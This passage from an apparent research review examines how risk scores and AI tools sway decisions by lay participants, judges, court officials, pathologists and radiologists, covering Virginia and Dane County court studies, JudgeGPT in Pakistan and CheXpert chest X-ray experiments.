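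The tool's influence differed by race when its estimate was higher than people's unaided estimate, at 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. The likely range for this gap is wide, from 0.02 to 0.25. When the tool's estimate was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. Overall, the tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a small difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

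Participants also went above the tool's estimate more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Race itself did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for other characteristics. Participants tended to add risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the tool had already counted and which were more common among the Black defendants in the data. Counting the same evidence twice can therefore make decisions unequal even if nobody deliberately treats race as a reason.

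Participants were also bad at judging when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had performed on their 25 defendants, and those who were most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse.

### Advice that arrives after a first answer

*Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) seems at first to show much less influence from machine advice. Its 103 participants, most with jury experience, predicted whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend. They then saw the prediction of a simple statistical model, were told that the model was right 68% of the time, and answered again. They changed only 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%.

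The 7.6% understates the model's influence, because participants had already agreed with the model in 3,692 cases and had nothing to change. They disagreed in the other 1,458 and switched to the model's answer in 340 of those, or 23%. A yes-or-no answer also does not register smaller changes, such as a fall from 80% to 55% in someone's estimate of the risk. The 7.6% therefore does not contradict the influence of 0.61 in Green and Chen's experiment. Participants may also have stayed close to their first answers because they had committed to them and could still see them.

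Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 72 correct answers. Given 390 changes, roughly 230 must have corrected a mistake and 160 must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, so the participants were far from selective in using the advice.

In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' data, the model's advice was at least as persuasive to people who disagreed with it when it predicted a new offence as when it predicted none. Disagreements fell by 26% (from 309 to 229) when the model predicted a new offence and by 18% (from 1,149 to 939) when it predicted none. The researchers concluded that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no new offence, but participants had expected far more reoffending than the model did, so they had many more chances to change their minds in that direction.

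The researchers then told new participants the true outcome after every case. This had no visible effect on their willingness to follow the advice, but each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Paying participants for correct predictions had no effect either. They followed the advice more when the researchers paid them to do so.

### When a judge and an AI disagree

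Japan has mixed panels on which citizens and professional judges decide verdicts and sentences together. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked whether such citizens would give more weight to a judge's opinion than to an AI's. Participants in two online experiments read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI, which was fictional, recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

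Swapping the recommendations had no significant effect in either experiment, although the researchers had expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy, such as that of a woman who had killed her violent husband. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average answer from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. The analyses covered 787 and 860 people, after more than half of the original participants had failed questions about what they had read.

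These results show only the relative influence of the two advisers, so they can't measure how strongly either one influenced people. If the judge and the AI had equally strong effects in opposite directions, the averages would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. A group with no recommendations, or with two that agreed, would have distinguished these possibilities. Watamura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues which suggests that both kinds of adviser can have an influence. Participants in that experiment moved toward sentencing requests from experts and from an AI, but gave the experts more weight when they wanted a heavier sentence.

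### Experiments with judges and probation officers

Few experiments have shown risk scores to people who work in courts. As late as 2026, the laboratory studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cited on how people respond to algorithmic advice in criminal cases had used lay participants.

In one exception, *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a defendant in a written case. The researchers randomly varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information. The information made judges less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate the poor one. Because these effects ran in opposite directions, an average across all the judges could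 have made the information look unimportant. Like Green and Chen's results, this suggests that a score's effect on a decision depends on what else the reader notices about the defendant.

McPhee and colleagues tested 309 court staff, of whom 79% were probation officers and only about 15% were judges or magistrates. They read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whose risk label the researchers assigned at random. Participants who saw the label "low" estimated a 17% chance that he would commit another crime, compared with 37% for "moderate" and just over 50% for "high" or "very high".

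This movement is less worrying than the wide disagreement about what a label meant. Estimates for the same boy with the same "low" label ranged from 0% to 50%.

Participants then learned that the boy had tested positive for marijuana while on probation, and said how likely they would be to revoke his probation and place him in a facility, or to recommend doing so. The label had no significant direct effect on their answers, though people who thought he was more likely to reoffend were more willing to remove him from home. Most considered removal excessive for this violation and put their chance of revoking his probation at about 10% on average, which left little room for a label to lower it.

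McPhee and colleagues also excluded 221 people who failed questions about the case. Participants who read the "very high" version were more likely to fail or skip the question about risk level, so the remaining groups may not have been fully comparable.

These two experiments show that risk information affects court professionals, but they do not provide an anchoring index for judges. Neither varied the number shown for the same defendant and measured how far the answers moved, as Vaccaro and Waldo did.

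### From lay participants to judges

Vaccaro and Waldo argued that scores would anchor judges much as they had anchored their participants, because expertise had made little difference in earlier anchoring research. The dice experiment supports part of this inference, since experienced lawyers moved toward numbers they knew were random. Northcraft and Neale's work on house prices supports it too. They gave the same task to professional estate agents and to business students with no property experience, and the anchoring index was 41% for the agents and 48% for the students.

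These results make it unlikely that judges are immune to risk scores, but they are weaker evidence of how much a score would influence them. The estate agents and lawyers saw those anchors once, while a judge may have seen hundreds of COMPAS scores and formed an opinion of them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay participants partly because judges differ in their experience of such tools and in local attitudes to bail, which would have made the effect of the advice harder to isolate.

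Judges can also respond to a case differently from other people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to law students and 31 US federal judges. The judges were influenced by a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant but not by precedent, while the students and GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. The sample of judges was small and they received no AI advice, but the result suggests that students and online workers may be poor stand-ins for judges.

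Accountability could strengthen or weaken the effect. Grgić-Hlača's participants did not use the advice differently when they were paid for accuracy, but they did when they were paid for following it. Small bonuses in an online task are a poor substitute for the pressures judges face, however. Fear of blame for ignoring a high score may lead judges to rely on scores more than lay participants do. But relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can also damage a judge's standing, a concern that *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines in pretrial decisions.

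The files in these experiments also contained much less information than real ones. Judges may read pre-sentence reports and statements from victims and lawyers, and they see how the defendant behaves in court. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested part of this difference by adding ten risk factors, such as employment and substance use, to some of the short profiles given to lay participants. The extra information helped a statistical model rank defendants by risk but helped the participants little or not at all.

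If judges also struggle to use a file with more information, their own estimates will be noisy and they should give more weight to a reasonably accurate score. But the file may contain relevant facts that the tool never received, such as a recent job offer, which give the judge a good reason to depart from the score. Lin and colleagues did not test this case, because their statistical model received all the additional facts too, and those facts were consistent and relevant to risk.

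The last difference is that most lay participants only made predictions, whereas experts have to make decisions, as *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out. A judge who thinks a defendant is likely to reoffend may still choose probation because the crime was minor. In McPhee's experiment, the risk label strongly affected estimates of reoffending but had no significant direct effect on placement. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, the warnings changed estimates but not bail decisions. The 35% to 41% in Vaccaro and Waldo's experiment measures how far scores moved lay people's risk ratings, and the scores' effect on actual sentences could be considerably smaller.

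## Risk scores and AI assistants in working courts

Judges deciding real cases move toward risk scores, but they often override them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. The evidence is thin because it covers only a few tools, nearly all of them in the United States.

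Many studies compare decisions before and after a court adopted a tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a tool. A court that had jailed 50% of defendants would then jail 39%. However, Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias.

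One reason is that courts rarely adopt a tool on its own. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants before trial after it began using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk tool. But the county also changed related policies, according to *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the tool. Better evidence comes from sentencing in Virginia and from a randomized trial of bail decisions in Wisconsin.

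### A tick box in Virginia

*Judging Risk* reports that Virginia was the first state to build a risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines to keep the lowest-risk drug and property offenders out of prison. The tool went statewide in 2002. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet that gives points for age, sex, employment, criminal record and a few other facts. If the total is below a cutoff, they tick a box on the cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guidelines' recommended sentence. A judge who wants the score itself has to look through the worksheets, and the score is not expressed as a probability of reoffending.

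Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with those who scored just above it. The two groups were alike in age, race, sex and recent convictions, but only those below the cutoff got the tick. Those defendants were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. This is the closest a working court has come to the experiment in which readers saw the same defendants with raised or lowered COMPAS scores.

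A judge who sees only the tick has some reason to respond to it, because people with a tick are less risky on average than people without one. But near the cutoff, a point or two on the worksheet made a large difference to the sentence, even though it is very weak evidence of how risky a person is.

Judges still used their discretion. They gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of the defendants the tool recommended for one, and to 16% of those it did not recommend.

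Stevenson and Doleac then tested whether the tool had changed sentencing overall by comparing defendants who were eligible and ineligible for the assessment, before and after 2002. The net effect on incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. They found no reliable fall in reoffending either.

The tick can affect decisions at the cutoff without changing the total number of defendants diverted from jail, because judges also reacted when it was missing. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 defendants get the tick, and that without the tool judges would have diverted 38% of those 400 and 20% of the other 600. With the tool they divert 44% and 16%, the actual Virginia rates. Then 24 more people with the tick avoid jail and 24 more people without it go to jail, so the total stays the same.

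### Why a second Virginia study reads differently

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Yi-Jen Ho of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the same state. The "AI" in the title is the same kind of risk score. Its recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

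Ho's findings are consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's. Ho's figures describe people who received a recommendation, and for those people, Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff shows an effect in the same direction. Their finding of no net change also counts people who did not receive a recommendation, some of whom got harsher sentences as a result. Ho's study shows that the recommendation helped those who got it, which is not enough to conclude that Virginia jailed fewer people.

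The studies also examined different questions about race. Ho compared Black and white offenders with similar risk and found that judges more often rejected recommendations of leniency for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get an alternative punishment, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap grew statewide after the tool arrived, though their data could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the half of judges who responded most to the tick, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. The two studies are mostly compatible, because a gap that existed before the tool can persist without growing. They differ on one point, since Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in how often judges followed a recommendation of leniency.

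Ho also reports that about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed the offender anyway. Ho concludes that following the advice reduces reoffending, but the figures do not establish this, because judges chose whom to jail. They may have jailed the low-scoring defendants who worried them for reasons missing from the worksheet. If so, that group might have reoffended more often whatever the sentence, and the gap would be a sign of good judgment.

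Stevenson and Doleac tested whether jail itself might have made those offenders more likely to reoffend. In their data, incarceration reduced reoffending, on balance, for up to seven years after sentencing.

### The selective labels problem

Any study that grades judges' decisions faces a similar difficulty. A court finds out whether a defendant would offend or miss a court date only if it releases that person. The judge's decisions therefore determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and researchers call this the selective labels problem.

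Suppose two defendants have the same score, but one has a sister in the courtroom who offers a place to stay. The judge releases that defendant, who stays out of trouble, and jails the other. A researcher who has only the scores might assume that the jailed defendant would have behaved just as well and count the jailing as a mistake. But the judge had a reason to expect otherwise that isn't in the data.

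Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a related "omitted payoff" problem. A judge who jails a low-risk burglar may have predicted the risk correctly but wanted to punish the burglary.

Researchers can work around selective labels by comparing strict and lenient judges. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, studied bail courts that assign cases to judges at random and where the law lets judges consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the behavior of the extra people released by lenient judges gives some idea of how the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

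The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. In a simulation, letting an algorithm decide cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%. But the simulation removed the judges' discretion, so it is weak evidence of what happens when judges receive the algorithm's output as advice.

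Another solution is to decide at random which cases come with a score.

### A randomized trial in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first randomized trial of a risk score in a working court. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, at the hearings where a court official decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can leave on a "signature bond", a signed promise to return.

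The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date and a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then turns these into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The early data cover 1,891 people at their first hearing. The percentages below follow from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published:

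| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges agreed with the PSA in 70% of the cases where they had not seen its recommendation, so the score's influence does not explain most of the agreement in the last column. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who had the PSA followed it, which appears to be a mistake.) The score's influence is the difference between the columns, which is 5.6 percentage points overall (standard error 2.0).

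As in Virginia, the score changed which defendants got the lenient decision more than it changed how many did. Judges gave signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and 705 of 948 cases with it.

The PSA printout reduced judges' disagreement with the PSA from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of 5.6 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. The relative figure is better for comparison with the laboratory results, because judges could move toward the PSA only where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. In the online experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, disagreements with the model fell by 20%. The tasks were different, and the courtroom figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of very roughly 6% to 32%, but on this measure there is no obvious gap between judges and online participants.

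The score did not make the decisions detectably more accurate. Researchers can test this despite selective labels because random assignment makes the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond about the same in both groups. Researchers can count how many of these people got a signature bond, but not how many had to post cash bail unnecessarily. Since the two add up to about the same share in each group, a group with more trouble-free signature bonds must have had correspondingly fewer unnecessary bail orders.

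In Imai and colleagues' counts, 52.4% of cases without the printout ended in a signature bond and no new crime, against 53.1% with it. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points, although nobody can tell which defendants received it unnecessarily. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of error together fell by less than two points, which could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their fuller analysis.

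They also found that always following the PSA would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. A judge who gave such a tool only a little weight would not be showing automation neglect.

### The final results from the trial

The researchers kept assigning cases until the end of 2019 and then followed them for two years. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the summary of their final report, reports that the score again moved decisions modestly in the direction it recommended. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the official had the PSA and 58% when the official decided without it.

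A new crime followed in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it. The researchers found no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of any effect on crime, though they are certain of neither. The score did not separate people well, since those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so choosing bail better could have prevented little crime. The lack of an effect on crime is therefore poor evidence that the score did not influence the officials.

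A risk score can tip a close decision. At one hearing reported by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 cash bail for a man and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### Which overrides help

An override improves a decision only if the judge has useful information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this with 62 judges in courts that assign cases at random. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations when they used their discretion.

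Angelova and colleagues then searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used. The more successful judges were much less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were much more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. Adding these facts to a statistical model made it better at predicting the more successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting the others'.

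Both groups of judges had private information, but only one group used it well. A rule that discouraged all overrides would prevent good ones as well as bad ones, and 62 judges are too few to show how common each kind is.

### Cover for a lenient decision

A recommendation can also affect how much blame a judge faces for a mistake. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A judge who releases someone with a low risk score can point to the score as a second opinion if that person reoffends. Stevenson and Doleac call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. The economist Alex Albright similarly argues that bail recommendations shield judges from blame.

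Judges in Virginia seem to have treated the absence of a high risk score as permission to be lenient, and the best evidence from the state comes from rape cases. Its separate tool for sex offenders raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300% for people with higher scores, and in rape cases it could only make the guidelines harsher. Yet after the state adopted it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

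Judges might instead have learned that these offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this explanation less convincing because the worksheet only ranks offenders and gives no probability of reoffending. In a later article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences for sexual assault became longer because the tool also raised the minimum sentence in those cases.

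Blame-shielding differs from anchoring because the judge's estimate of the risk need not change. A score that only the judge could see would still work as an anchor, but it would not protect the judge from blame. No court study has compared private scores with scores that others can see, so part of the shift in judges' decisions toward the scores in Virginia and Wisconsin may not come from anchoring.

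### Why courts look different from the laboratory

Part of the gap comes from what researchers measure. Bail studies mostly record a choice between two options, which hides smaller changes in a judge's estimate of the risk. The suggestion can also be coarser, since a ticked box conveys much less than a COMPAS score out of ten.

The best-documented explanation for overrides is that judges have aims besides preventing crime. Virginia's worksheet adds 13 points for being under 30, more than the 9 it adds for five or more previous incarcerations as an adult. Judges tend to see youth as a reason for mercy. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 from jail than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

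Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed the tool in every case, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points. In the published version of the study (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. The judges may have believed the score and disagreed about what to do with it, which would look like automation neglect to someone who considered only how much weight they gave the score.

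Some overrides have a practical cause. Research by Garrett and colleagues, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, suggests that judges are more likely to divert low-risk offenders in counties that offer alternatives such as mental health treatment.

Private information probably explains some overrides too, but the evidence is mixed. Officials in Dane County read a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family. But in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction of reoffending from court records and found that it did not explain when judges departed from the recommendation. Their test could not account for anything missing from the records, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

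Judges who see a risk score may also be influenced by other numbers. In a 1975 study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail, but they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In Virginia, most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and the lawyers have often agreed on a sentence before the judge sees the file. Judges who respond weakly to a risk score may therefore still be anchored by another number. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied human errors in calculating guideline sentences, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count that study as evidence that anchoring affects real sentences.

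Many judges also distrust the scores. In a survey of Virginia judges, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One told researchers, "I also don't go to psychics." Virginia judges appeared to use the tool less over the years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as a sign against automation bias, and it counts against the idea that reliance always grows with habit, at least for a simple checklist.

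Weak statistical power is only a partial explanation. The Dane County trial was large enough to detect the shift in decisions, and the finding of no net change in Virginia is precise. The trial's evidence on accuracy is less precise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered, but a simple comparison of Imai and colleagues' counts is compatible with anything from an error rate about nine percentage points lower to one five or six points higher, so the early data could be consistent with a moderately helpful or moderately harmful score.

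### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Unlike risk scores, which give a judge a number or a tick, an AI assistant can write part of the ruling. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the first large field experiment with such a tool, JudgeGPT, which they built with Pakistan's judiciary. It answers questions and drafts text using Pakistani statutes and court rulings.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of the country's trial judges, to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT. Only about a quarter of the judges were already familiar with language models. The JudgeGPT training increased use fourfold compared with the general course.

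Mehmood and colleagues used court records to compare how many cases were resolved in districts with more and fewer judges in the group that got both the tool and the specific training. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3% over the average. The rate of appeals fell slightly. Opinions by judges with access contained more text that a classifier labelled as AI-generated, but the writing scored no worse for quality and perhaps a little better. The researchers found little evidence of increased gender or religious bias.

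These results measure output and quality. The experiment did not test whether rulings moved toward what JudgeGPT had written, so it does not show how strongly the tool anchors judges. If a judge adopted a mistaken legal analysis from it, the case could still close sooner and the opinion could still read well. The mistake would come up on appeal only if the losing side noticed it and could afford to challenge it. To measure anchoring, researchers would have to give judges different drafts for the same case and compare the rulings.

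The chat logs offer some indirect evidence. Judges used JudgeGPT mainly to clarify legal concepts and to help with drafting. The specific training steered them toward improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to check. A judge who asks for better wording has usually decided the case already, but one who asks what the law requires, or reads a summary instead of the evidence, may still be undecided.

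## AI readings of medical images

Researchers can rarely check whether a judge decided correctly, but many medical images have a known answer, from a biopsy, years of follow-up or a panel of specialists. Researchers can therefore show clinicians the same images with and without an AI suggestion, and count the mistakes it corrects and those it causes. In these studies, clinicians move toward wrong AI readings, sometimes substantially, and often underuse correct ones.

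### What the reader sees

Some programs give a number. A program that counts cells on a tissue slide gives a percentage, and CheXpert, the chest X-ray model, gives a probability for each condition it covers. A pathologist or radiologist can adjust their own estimate part of the way toward that number.

Some mammography programs suggest a BI-RADS category, the standard grade that radiologists give a mammogram, from normal to highly suspicious. Others outline suspicious regions and score each one. With these programs, an unmarked image also suggests that nothing is suspicious, because the reader knows that the program has analyzed it.

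AI scores are easy to misread. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Pesapane warns that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, and that a coloured map over an image shows where the program reacted but not why.

An AI's reading of an image can change a clinician's conclusion or only their confidence in it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's. Those who changed the category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident can therefore become more confident in a diagnosis without looking at the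 image again.

### Estimating tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues studied a task that pathologists do by eye, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, and pathologists' quick estimates differ widely.

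The 28 participants (25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff) estimated the percentage on 20 images. Two weeks later they did so again, with an AI's estimate and the cells it had detected shown on the screen. The AI was a working system, and its errors were real. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

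| | Average error alone (percentage points) | Average error with AI | Weight on own estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 10-second limit | 15.3 | 12.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Participants were more accurate with the AI, although some of the improvement could be practice, because the round with the AI always came second.

Rosbach and colleagues interpret the higher weight that pathologists gave the AI under the time limit as stronger anchoring. It could also be sensible, because the pathologists' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry, so an ideal user would have relied on the AI more. If the AI's errors had a standard deviation of 13 points and the pathologists' rose from 13.6 to 15.3, the ideal weight on the AI would rise from 0.52 to 0.58, close to the increase that the researchers measured.

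### Counting the harmful switches

The researchers counted an estimate of the share of tumour cells as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true figure. They chose 25% because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, the participant switched to the AI's side of 25%. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 were harmful, meaning that a correct estimate became wrong.

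The AI reduced the average error, but among these switches it spoiled more answers than it corrected. Both can happen because the average error depends on how far estimates are from the true figure, while a switch depends only on which side of the line an estimate falls. Suppose 30% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. A pathologist who first says 60% and then, after seeing the AI's figure, says 24% has reduced the error from 30 points to 6, but has crossed the line and made a harmful switch. The final estimates in the 38 harmful switches were wrong by 23.6 points on average, so not all of them were near misses like this one.

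The published rate of harmful switches, 7% (38 of 560 readings), understates how often they happened when they were possible. A harmful switch can occur only when the pathologist is right at first and the AI is wrong, which was not the case for most of the readings. If the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% cutoff for no more than half of the images, at most 280 readings could have ended in a harmful switch, and the rate among those readings is at least 14%. If it was wrong on only five images, the rate is at least 27%.

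Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% rate falls within the 6% to 11% reported in earlier medical studies. This is weak evidence of a stable human tendency, because a rate calculated from all cases also depends on how often the AI was wrong.

Some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who judges the same difficult slide twice will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below, and the change counts as a switch if the AI's estimate is on the same side as the second. The overall weight on the AI, 0.44, may likewise be too high, because no group made both estimates without the AI.

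The same gap affects an encouraging result. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and only 0.30 when it was further away. Good judgment about when to trust the AI may explain some of this difference, but pathologists who ignored the AI would also show such a difference. A second estimate tends to be near the truth, so it will usually be closer to the more accurate of the first estimate and the AI's figure.

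Harmful switches were as common under the time limit as without it, with 19 in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were worse under the limit (27.8 points against 19.4), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that hurrying made automation bias more severe. But with only 19 cases in each group and such varied errors, the gap could easily be chance. The countdown was also a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting rather than a clock on each one.

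### Chest X-rays read with CheXpert

Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 227 professional radiologists and the X-rays of 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologist saw CheXpert's probabilities and whether the radiologist saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert never received. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities around the heart.

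The researchers judged accuracy against the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the patient's history. By this standard, CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants. But when the researchers used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, CheXpert was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of them. The main results on how radiologists used the AI held under several alternative standards.

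The radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see CheXpert's probabilities, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. Seeing the AI's output narrowed the gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's by 18%, so they had not ignored it. They also took about 4% longer with the AI.

Distrust of the AI or unfamiliarity with it seems unlikely to explain the result. All participants saw fifty example X-rays with CheXpert's output and read about its accuracy. Only 16% said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Offering a bonus for accuracy to randomly chosen participants made no significant difference.

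The average effect was zero because gains on some cases offset losses on others. Radiologists improved when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They also improved on cases they had been unsure about, and got worse on cases where they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to the two errors they identified with their log-odds model: giving the AI too little weight and neglecting shared evidence. Only neglecting shared evidence can make the AI harmful.

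When CheXpert's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although an ideal user would have lowered them. Only about 15% of the answers were positive by the panel's standard, so a CheXpert probability of 30% is twice the usual rate and looks like a warning. But much of that 30% reflects signs the radiologist has already seen, such as a faint shadow.

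The researchers then sorted the readings by how overlooking the shared evidence would affect a radiologist. Error in the table is the distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Where neglecting shared evidence leads | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than warranted | 25.1% | −0.095 |
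| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Large gains in a quarter of the readings and smaller losses in the rest cancel out almost exactly.

### Did the radiologists remember the AI's answer?

An experiment that shows people the same image twice has to rule out that they remember it from the first time. One part of the CheXpert study tested for this by having 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in four sessions at least two weeks apart. They read each patient's X-rays once with neither AI nor the clinical history, once with each alone, and once with both.

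The clinicians' estimates moved toward CheXpert's when its output was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. In older anchoring research, a number could still influence an estimate after a week. Here, a gap of two weeks and dozens of other patients was apparently enough to remove the effect.

Unlike the pathology study, this one includes a comparison, because the radiologists sometimes read an X-ray again without the AI. Image features that both the radiologists and CheXpert could detect therefore cannot explain the shift toward CheXpert.

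### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists combine the AI's view poorly with their own, a hospital might do better to use the two separately. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to a radiologist alone, to CheXpert alone, or to a radiologist who could see CheXpert's output. Their rule for assigning cases used only CheXpert's probability and weighed the harm of mistakes against a cost of about $10 for each reading by a radiologist.

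If a missed finding costs less than about $100, CheXpert should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about 51%, most of them without AI help. When the researchers set the rule for assigning cases to make the fewest costly mistakes, it outperformed an unaided radiologist and still saved $4.90 per case.

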